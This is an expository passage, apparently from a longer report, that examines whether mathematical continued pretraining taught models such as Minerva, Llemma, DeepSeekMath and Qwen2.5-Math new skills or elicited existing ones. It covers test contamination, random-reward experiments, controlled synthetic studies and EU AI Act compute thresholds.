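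The team also removed MATH training problems that were nearly the same as test problems. In one of them, the task is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and the matching test problem uses 9 instead of 8. This filter was stricter than a search for exact copies, but the result below suggests that many copies of test problems remained in the pretraining text or were already in the text used to train the starting model.

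### Completing problems from their opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem in the 500-problem subset of MATH and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly. The models always picked the most probable next token. The researchers ran the same test on 100 problems from the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which came out after the models.

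| Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | From 80% | From 60% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| MATH: Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| MATH: Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| LiveMathBench: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, such as an instruction to simplify the answer, so even new problems produced a few matches when the models were given 80% of the text. Guessing cannot explain the 39.2% match rate with the shortest prefix. In one example, the general Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question correctly, with whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama completed it as a different problem.

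The general model had evidently been trained on many of the problems before the mathematical stage began. The version with the extra training completed more than twice as many problems when given the first 60% of the text. The extra training data therefore probably included further copies, though the model may also have become better at predicting mathematical text in general.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the right answer when shown only part of a problem. Given the first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 53.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 2.4%. But that Llama is a poor comparison, because it was a base model tested without a few-shot prompt and solved only 1.6% of the complete problems. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a better comparison, solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the incomplete ones, about a third as many. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about three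 quarters as many incomplete problems as complete ones.

These results show that Qwen's training text included MATH problems, but not how many points those problems added to its score. A model that recalls the rest of a question may still have to work out the answer, and Llemma did no better on test problems that appeared in its training text than on others. Qwen's recall is still much stronger evidence of memorization than a text match, which shows only that a problem was in the training text. Minerva's memorization checks did not include a completion test.

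### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the DeepSeekMath team, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on the 500-problem subset before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 sampled answers | 27.1 |
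| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box command | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points must have come from something already in the model.

The same rewards did little for other model families. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when right answers earned the reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Mirage or Method?*. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same subset rose from 32.5% to 38.6% when right answers were rewarded and fell to 26.8% when rewards were random.

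Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted the output itself, since it could not run the code. It was correct in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

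If the model had used code on every problem with the same 60.9% accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. In a direct test, making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of the general Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6.

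### Why chance might favour good habits

Under GRPO, random rewards give every answer an expected advantage of zero, so one would expect the model to drift without improving. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a safeguard that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than about 20% in an update. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06, but a token at 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones and strengthens what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math included code reasoning.

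Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found that clipping was needed for a reliable gain, though their runs without it varied a lot from one random seed to the next.

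Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers can earn a reward by luck. Suppose the model writes G answers and c of them are right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewarding exactly the right answers would give them a total push of

c(G − c)/G.

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, so the expected push towards right answers is zero for both strong and weak models. When c of G answers are right, the variance of the loss is c(G − c)/(4G), which is 1.0 for 8 right answers out of 16 and 0.44 for 14. This explains why training is steadier for a strong model on easy problems, but not why the model should improve.

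Chen and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the formula. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve nearly as much. The Llama result shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen, but it does not rule out memorization, because they report signs of contamination in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

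### A better prompt gives much the same gain

Much of the gain disappears if the starting model gets a more suitable prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% when they wrapped each problem in the markers of Qwen's official chat format and 72.2% without them. Training with random rewards had raised the score to 70.8%, which is less than the starting model scored without the markers. Training with rewards for correct answers raised it to 78.5%.

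Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most had understated the score before training. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under a standard evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. About a fifth of the model's answers on this test ended in repetition, which can keep it from reaching a final answer. A worked example may help it stop.

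*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao and colleagues, reports that one prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. A model cannot learn competition mathematics from such a prompt, so these gains are elicitation.

### Skill or memory

The prompts and random rewards brought out something that was already in Qwen2.5-Math's weights. It may have been mathematical skill, including a tendency to write code, that almost any further training brings out. If so, the mathematical pretraining had given the model a new capability or strengthened an existing one. But it may instead have been memorized test problems and answers, in which case the pretraining had raised the score on this benchmark without a matching rise in ability.

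Wu and colleagues favour the memory explanation, and tested it on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Rewards based on the right answer steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, until it did better on average than the best of 16 answers from the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. But the expressions had 5 or 10 steps and often required many decimal places, so the model could almost never get an answer exactly right. If random rewards only bring out existing skills, they should fail on such a task too. The experiment therefore does not rule out the skill explanation, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it does.

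Competition problems from 2025 are a closer match to MATH. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This supports the memory explanation, but each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

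In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As they trained the model with wrong rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole, while Llama and OLMo became worse at both. They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original and located what they describe as a trigger for memorized answers in layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated problems by changing the strength of particular neurons in those layers.

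Their definition of a leaked problem weakens this evidence. They counted every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which includes problems it solved with a skill it had not been using. They also treated a set of science problems from the Minerva paper as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only 0.37% of those problems when given the first 60% of each. On the newer LiveMathBench, they found a small gain on the same problems whether the rewards were right, wrong or random, and they attribute it to better formatting and existing ability.

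### Gains on problems the models had not seen

*Mirage or Method?* reports that random rewards raised scores on a test that showed no signs of contamination. The test was the operations section of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete any of its problems from the opening. Random rewards still raised Qwen from 27.2% to 53.6% and the fine-tuned Llama from 60.4% to 69.2%. Rewarding any answer in the right format raised Qwen's score by 10 points, so format explains part of its 26.4-point gain from random rewards.

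On puzzles and ciphers, where the models had rarely found a right answer even with many samples, random rewards did not help. Rewards for right answers helped in both cases. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's pass@k on a task is a better predictor than contamination of whether poor rewards will work. A high pass@k on MATH could come from skill or memory, but memory is an unlikely source of success on these problems.

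In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2 7B's training on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of them. Training with random rewards added 4.3 points on average, and training with rewards for right answers added 79.5. After mid-training on another 5 billion tokens from a mix that included high-quality and task-focused text, the model solved 13.5%, and training with random rewards added 26.8 points. Mid-training of this kind resembles continued pretraining, and it made an existing ability much easier to bring out.

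In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded the answers at random. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real questions from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. The model had no mathematics problems to learn from in these runs, so it must already have had the ability.

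These effects are erratic. Only four of the eight runs after 5 billion tokens improved greatly, and across twelve copies of the model from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The experiments show that random rewards can draw out real skill, but not that they did so in Qwen2.5-Math on MATH. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues warn in the February 2026 revision of their paper that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

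### How much memory would change the human comparison

Qwen2.5-Math would still beat the lowest human score, 40%, even if contamination had inflated its results a lot. The fine-tuned 7B model scores 83.6%, so memorization would have to account for 43.6 points to bring it down to that level. Only 8.6 points would bring it down to the third-best student's 75%, which is plausible because the base model can complete over half of the problems when given the first 60% of their text. For the 72B base model, less than two points would erase its lead over the second-lowest human score.

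Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in common test problems, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. But when they rewrote the story around a problem, the model stopped using code, its best method, so its use of code may depend on familiar wording.

Qwen2.5-Math's results on new competitions also show some real skill. Wu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 10.4% on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, compared with 0.4% for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned Qwen model had scored only slightly higher on the 2024 exam, at 12.3%, while the base model fell from 18.3% to 6.9%. Thirty problems a year are too few to measure the effect of memorization, but the fine-tuned model's lead over Llama on an exam that neither could have seen must come from something other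 than copied test problems.

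## Experiments that control what the model had already learned

The developers of PaLM, Llama 2 and Qwen2 have not published their full training text, so outsiders cannot tell how much mathematics those models knew before any further training. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. Others give copies of one starting model different kinds of training, as DeepSeek did with its 1.3-billion-parameter model, or limit how much training can change the weights.

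### Word problems with a known number of steps

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on computer-generated word problems. For each problem, a program generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival.

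In one of their examples, Westhaven City has three public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and two medical schools. Finding the total takes two additions, 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8. To make the problem harder, the program makes the number of schools in another city depend on that total. The number of operations determines the difficulty and the story provides the context, so the experimenters can change each independently.

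A solution counts as correct only if every step matches the graph and the final answer is right. Pass@k on these problems therefore excludes the lucky guesses that make Llama 2's 72.0% on MATH hard to interpret.

Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards the model could solve nearly all such problems at least once in 128 samples. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20.

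Small errors accumulating over longer solutions would not produce such a steep drop. Suppose the model solves 99% of ten-operation problems at least once in 128 samples, and every step has the same independent chance of error. Then each sample has a 3.5% chance of being right, which implies about 72% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, pass@128 would still be 57% for fifteen operations and 15% for twenty. The model evidently lacked something that longer problems need, perhaps a way to keep track of more quantities.

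### When reinforcement learning added new capability

Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek's GRPO method on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Whichever range they used, single-answer scores on problems with 2 to 10 operations rose but pass@128 did not. DeepSeek had found the same pattern for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

The results differed on harder problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on easier problems (7 to 10 operations) or much harder ones (17 to 20) made little progress. The model already solved the easy ones, and it almost never earned a reward on the hard ones.

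So the same algorithm, applied to the same model, elicited existing ability on familiar problems and, within a budget of 128 samples, produced new capability on problems just beyond them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about reinforcement learning, since those that found no gain in pass@k mostly used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining text covers well. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how well most models' pretraining text covers MATH.

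### How little exposure is enough

To study context, the researchers pretrained models on zoo problems of every difficulty and varied the small share of school problems, which had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations. Models failed to learn the harder school problems when school problems had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When the share was 1%, or about 100 million tokens, the models learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

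The 1% threshold is not a general rule. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty. Models then improved on school problems even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. The content of the rare examples evidently matters as well as their number.

The web text used to train PaLM and Llama 2 surely contained some competition mathematics, so both models probably had at least some initial ability in most of the topics on MATH. If so, reinforcement learning could have improved them a good deal without any mathematical pretraining. But the experiment also shows that ordinary next-token training, which includes continued pretraining, can supply initial ability that reinforcement learning cannot create on its own.

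Better preparation also left less for reinforcement learning to add. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the hardest test problems most, by more than 22 points, when problems near the top of the pretraining range made up 20% of the text. With a larger share of such problems, the model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained less from it.

### The 10.8% advantage of mid-training

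Zhang and colleagues also added a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which they call mid-training. They note that some other papers call it continued pretraining. The model still predicted tokens, but 80% of the text was now problems with 11 to 14 operations and their solutions. The other 20% came from the original range, to keep the model from forgetting it.

A fair comparison needs equal computing power. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P calculations per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10P: 2P to generate the token, 2P to run a reference copy of the model, and 6P to update the weights. A token of reinforcement learning therefore costs as much as 10/6, or 5/3, tokens of mid-training:

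equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × samples per problem × tokens per sample.

For 102,400 problems with six samples of 2,048 tokens each, this comes to 2.1 billion tokens.

With a fixed training budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training gave the best single-answer scores on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but spending 80% on reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems.

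The paper's appendix qualifies this result. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although combining it with mid-training still gave better single-answer scores. With enough computing power, the model could therefore learn to solve those problems without mid-training, which mainly reduced the amount of computing needed. However, this model already had some success on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The school experiment suggests that a model with no initial success might not learn to solve such problems with any amount of computing.

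These experiments differ from Minerva in several ways. The models have a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and handle only four operations, and Minerva 540B is 5,400 times their size. Their mid-training text consists of worked solutions at exactly the right level, so it resembles a fine-tuning set such as MetaMathQA more than web pages and papers. The problems are also hard in a different way. Counting operations does not capture what makes the MATH problem about dividing 1 + 2 + … + 2^100 by 7 hard, because its solution is short.

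Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, provide some evidence that the link between the stages holds more widely. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and versions of it with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and ended with higher scores. This need not conflict with the shrinking gains that Zhang and colleagues found, because gains shrink only once pretraining covers most of the tested material.

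### Llama before and after mathematical training

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used real models and real mathematical text, so they did not know everything the models had already learned. Their starting point was that reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems greatly improved Qwen2.5-3B but hardly helped Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and lowered its score on GSM8K, a difference that had puzzled several groups. Llama typically began its answers with a box command for the final answer, then repeated itself up to the limit of 4,096 tokens.

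The researchers trained copies of Llama on different mathematical datasets, using 20 billion tokens for each, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every copy. The copy trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a set of carefully filtered and rewritten web pages, improved substantially under reinforcement learning. The copy trained on FineMath-4plus, another set of mathematical web pages, gained little and fell back into repetitive output. Longer training cannot explain the difference, since both copies saw the same number of tokens.

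Some of the benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the checkpoints saved after 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar few-shot scores, but after reinforcement learning the 100-billion checkpoint scored higher. The few-shot scores of base models, including Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath, can therefore understate what continued pretraining has added.

For the final models, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Nearly three quarters of the text came from MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a 74-billion-token collection which they built, so each model trained on it about twice. They then made three versions of each model by training each version on 20 billion tokens of a different mixture while lowering the learning rate. The MATH scores below were measured before any reinforcement learning, with a few-shot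 prompt and one answer per problem.

| Size | Original Llama | After 200 billion tokens | Best version after 20 billion more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.3% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 24.9% | 32.7% |
| 8B | 21.4% | 37.0% | 44.8% |

The best 8B version passed the lowest human score, 40%, with one answer per problem, but only after the last stage. In that stage, 30% of the text was questions and answers, many of them derived from the training problems of benchmarks such as MATH. For the 3B model, the stage added about 0.4 points per billion tokens, compared with 0.08 in the long stage before it. Practice on similar problems and the falling learning rate probably explain much of this faster improvement, so this part of the gain looks more like fine-tuning than like learning from mathematical web pages.

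The 3B version trained on long worked solutions stayed ahead of the original Llama throughout reinforcement learning and caught up with Qwen2.5-3B. Since the reinforcement learning was the same, training on the mathematical text must have either given Llama an ability the original lacked or let it use one the original could not.

That something may have been a habit more than mathematical skill. A model that boxes an answer before doing any work and then repeats itself has a problem with format, and the researchers found that a small amount of instruction-following data, a different prompt and a gradually rising length limit made training steadier. They did not test whether fine-tuning the original Llama on a few thousand worked solutions would have stopped the repetition. They leave separating the effects of question-and-answer format from those of content to future work. They had also used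 a language model to rewrite their web pages, which could have both made the layout clearer and added missing steps.

Memorization also complicates the comparison. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH problems from their openings, so matching Qwen on MATH is an uncertain standard. Llama may have been contaminated from the start too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score of 51.2% on MATH for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 15% for the older Pythia-1.4B. The completion test found far weaker signs of memorization in Llama, but it used a different method and a larger Llama model.

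A similar comparison outside mathematics gave a more modest result. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with 100 billion tokens of mid-training led its counterpart by about two points on a programming test after both had the same fine-tuning. It kept that lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning but did not extend it. The paper concludes only that the advantage survives, not that mid-training increases what reinforcement learning can add.

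### Limiting how far the weights can move

Continued pretraining changes a model's weights much more than reinforcement learning does. *PRISM* (2026) found that mid-training altered over 90% of a model's parameters, while reinforcement learning left over 93% of them within 1% of their previous values. But this does not prove that such a large change was needed to raise the score. An experimenter can test that by restricting the change and checking whether the score still rises.

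In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, the starting point for Code Llama and Llemma, on up to 20 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, the web collection that Llemma had also used. They updated all the weights in one version and changed them only through low-rank adapters in the others. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices, and its rank is their width. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 0.8% as many trainable numbers as the full matrix, and a rank-256 adapter has 12.5%.

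The test was GSM8K.

| OpenWebMath tokens | All weights | Rank 256 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16.5% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| 2 billion | 15.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| 4 billion | 22.4% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| 8 billion | 23.8% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| 16 billion | 28.3% | 20.3% | 15.2% |
| 20 billion | 29.3% | 20.2% | 15.8% |

Training a rank-16 adapter on 20 billion tokens of mathematics had almost no effect. Even the largest adapter's final score was lower than the score full training reached with 4 billion tokens.

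Full training was also slow to help, with no clear rise in score until between 2 and 4 billion tokens. If the model had only needed to learn how to lay out an answer, it should have improved sooner, since 2 billion tokens is about a thousand times the size of the MATH training set. The learning rate explains part of the delay, because it was still increasing for the first 0.8 billion tokens.

The adapters did much better when trained on worked problems. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2 on the 103 million tokens of MetaMathQA. Full training reached 64.2% on GSM8K, while the rank 256 adapter reached 63.4% and the rank 16 adapter reached 58.0%. A small update was therefore enough to produce most of the gain, which was much larger than the gain from OpenWebMath. This fits what Donoway and colleagues found, that adapters fall short once the data contain too much information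 per trained parameter.

The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that continued pretraining teaches and fine-tuning elicits. OpenWebMath trains a model to predict everything on a page, including forum small talk and theorems that never come up in school word problems. An adapter may lack the capacity to learn all of this even if it could easily learn the part that matters for GSM8K. Morris and colleagues trained an update of just 13 numbers, which shows how small an update can be enough when the reward depends only on the answer. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide to training with adapters, reports that adapters match full training in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

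Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes that full training made in models trained on program code, not mathematics. The rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter after only 0.25 billion tokens, and it kept growing. They caution that a low-rank solution might exist even though training did not find it, and they show that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a lot.

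Of the experiments here, this one has the starting model closest to those behind the MATH scores, so model size is not much of an obstacle to applying its result to them. The choice of test is a bigger obstacle, because fine-tuning had erased Llemma's lead over Llama 2 on GSM8K but not on MATH. Small adapters might likewise fall further behind on competition problems than they did on this test.

### Specialist text from the start or only at the end

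All the models so far received their extra mathematics late. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a paper from the data company DatologyAI, tested whether the timing matters. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens. One model's text was all general, while in others up to 5% came from a specialist collection. Afterwards they fine-tuned every model on that same collection. The mathematical one, ProofPile, had about 300 million tokens of proofs, so a 2% share meant

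200 billion × 0.02 ÷ 300 million ≈ 13 passes

through it before fine-tuning began.

After fine-tuning, the best model trained on proofs early had a 1.5% lower loss on unseen proofs than the model trained on them only at the end. It also needed 1.56 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the other model's best result. On a four-option multiple-choice version of MATH, mixing in proofs early raised scores by up to 6 points.

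The extra passes alone do not explain this. Baek and colleagues let the model that started late on the proofs repeat them until its loss on unseen proofs stopped falling, after about five passes in their experiments. It then began to memorize the proofs. During pretraining, the general text around the proofs limited memorization, so the model could benefit from many more passes.

The 1-billion-parameter model with early proofs closed 133% of the gap between ordinary models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so it overtook the larger one. DatologyAI's web summary of *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes this as beating the larger model by 33%, which exaggerates its lead. If the small model's 1.5% improvement is 133% of the gap, the gap was only about 1.1%, and the small model finished about 0.4% ahead.

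Both models had the same fine-tuning on the same proofs. If general text had already given the model without early exposure the full ability, fine-tuning should have elicited it, and the two models should have performed equally well. They did not, so early exposure built something that later training on the same material failed to supply. It is less clear how much of that is mathematical ability, because the loss on proofs also falls when a model learns notation and style, and the multiple-choice version of MATH requires a model only to choose an answer, not to produce one.

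The paper's advice to add specialist data as early as possible depends on having enough of it. In tests with sheet music in text form, mixing the data in early helped when there were 300 million tokens of it. With 30 million, it was better to wait until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, because mixing it in for longer repeated the music too often. Mixing general text into fine-tuning slowed overfitting but did not make up for adding the specialist data late.

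Scarcity is also the main reason to be careful about applying the result to Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath. Their collections were at least a hundred times as large as the ProofPile collection used here, and the models passed through most of the text only a few times. Overfitting to a small collection explains most of the disadvantage of starting late, and these models were at much less risk of it. But Baek and colleagues found in the music tests that early mixing helped larger models more, up to the 3 billion parameters they tried. No one has trained a model of Minerva's size both ways.

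## How large the training was, and where rules draw the line

A controlled experiment on a model of Minerva's size would be very expensive, and nobody could run one for every modified model. Rules therefore tend to rely on the computing power used for the further training, which is easier to count. By this measure the mathematical training was modest, using about 2% to 21% of the computing power already used to train the same model.

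### Six operations per parameter per token

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, give a common approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Minerva 540B has 540 billion parameters and its continued pretraining used 26 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 540 billion × 26 billion, or about 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

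| Model | Further training, in 10^21 operations | Tokens before it | Share of earlier compute | Gain on MATH, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 8.5 | 780 billion | 21% | 12.6 points |
| Minerva 62B | 41 | 780 billion | 14% | 23.2 |
| Minerva 540B | 84 | 780 billion | 3.3% | 24.8 |
| Llemma 7B | 7.1 | 2.5 trillion | 7% | 13.5 |
| Llemma 34B | 10 | 2.5 trillion | 2% | 12.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 21 | about 4 trillion | 12.5% | 23.7 |
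| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | at least 46 | 18 trillion | at least 5.6% | no matching baseline |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | at least 430 | 18 trillion | at least 5.6% | no matching baseline |

Some of these entries are approximate. Llemma 7B was planned to train on 200 billion tokens, which would give 8.4 × 10^21 operations and a share of 8%, but the run stopped at about 170 billion. DeepSeekMath's share assumes that the general model it was built on had trained on 2 trillion tokens before DeepSeek added 2 trillion more, mostly code. Counting only the second 2 trillion would double the share to 25%. The Qwen entries assume a single pass over a corpus of one trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues report a corpus of over a trillion tokens and do not give the number of passes, so the true figures are probably higher.

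The number of parameters is the same before and after the further training, so it cancels out, and the share is the number of new tokens divided by the number of old ones. This is why Minerva 540B's share is less than a sixth of Minerva 8B's, even though its further training used ten times as much compute. The share also depends on how much earlier training there was. Minerva 8B's 164 billion tokens were 21% of PaLM's training, but would be 0.9% of Qwen2.5's.

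### What the extra compute was worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a score after some enhancement, such as fine-tuning, a better prompt or a calculator. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

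The review includes no new experiments. For most techniques, its method was to look for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one from the same family, which gives a lower limit on the gain. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

The survey lists Minerva under "data cleaning". Its additional training used about 10% as much compute as PaLM's training, more than any other entry. On MATH, the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 67-fold, because Minerva 8B scored 14.1% while PaLM 540B, with 67 times as many parameters and the same number of training tokens, scored 8.8%. On GSM8K, the gain was equivalent to only about a 5-fold increase.

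The 10% estimate is probably too high. Davidson and colleagues calculated it from hardware time, assuming 1,024 chips running for 29 days, but the token counts give 3.3%. Google labels this generation of hardware by the number of processor cores, and each chip has two, so the "v4-1024" system that Lewkowycz and colleagues used probably had 512 chips, which would halve the estimate to about 5%. Minerva's much smaller batches may explain the rest of the gap, since they tend to leave chips partly idle.

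The survey also gives a best estimate of 1,700 for the MATH gain, but the method is unreliable here. PaLM's score rose from 1.5% at 8 billion parameters to 8.8% at 540 billion, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, getting from PaLM 8B's 1.5% to Minerva 8B's 14.1% takes more than three tenfold increases. With majority voting, the same method gives a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that scores don't rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. They also warn that a gain can be high because ordinary training does little for a benchmark, even if the enhancement doesn't do a lot.

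A large gain from a small amount of training can mean that the training elicited an existing ability, or that it supplied material the model had lacked. A model that has read only English would learn little Hungarian from ten times as much English, but a good deal from a small amount of Hungarian. Its compute-equivalent gain on a Hungarian test would be enormous, even though the ability was new. PaLM had trained on neither of Minerva's two mathematical collections, so its large gain on MATH could also have come from material it had lacked.

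The later models fit this explanation. The general Qwen2 models were probably trained on much more mathematics than PaLM, and the 7B version scored 44.2% on MATH. The 1.5B version scored 44.4% after mathematical training, a gain of about 5 points. Mathematical training raised scores much less for models that already did well on the test. Copies of MATH problems in Qwen's training text could also have produced some of that pattern.

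### More than a third of the original compute

Under the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If another company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original was among the most powerful models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk. In that case, the new provider must also evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks.

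The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of the models in the table reaches the one-third threshold. Minerva 540B would have needed 260 billion tokens, ten times as many as it had, and Llemma 7B would have needed over 800 billion. The test would not apply to most of them anyway, because the Commission counts a model as the same model when its provider develops it further, and Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all started from their own models. Only Llemma's researchers modified someone else's model, and they may not count as a commercial provider, since they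 were mostly academics releasing a research model.

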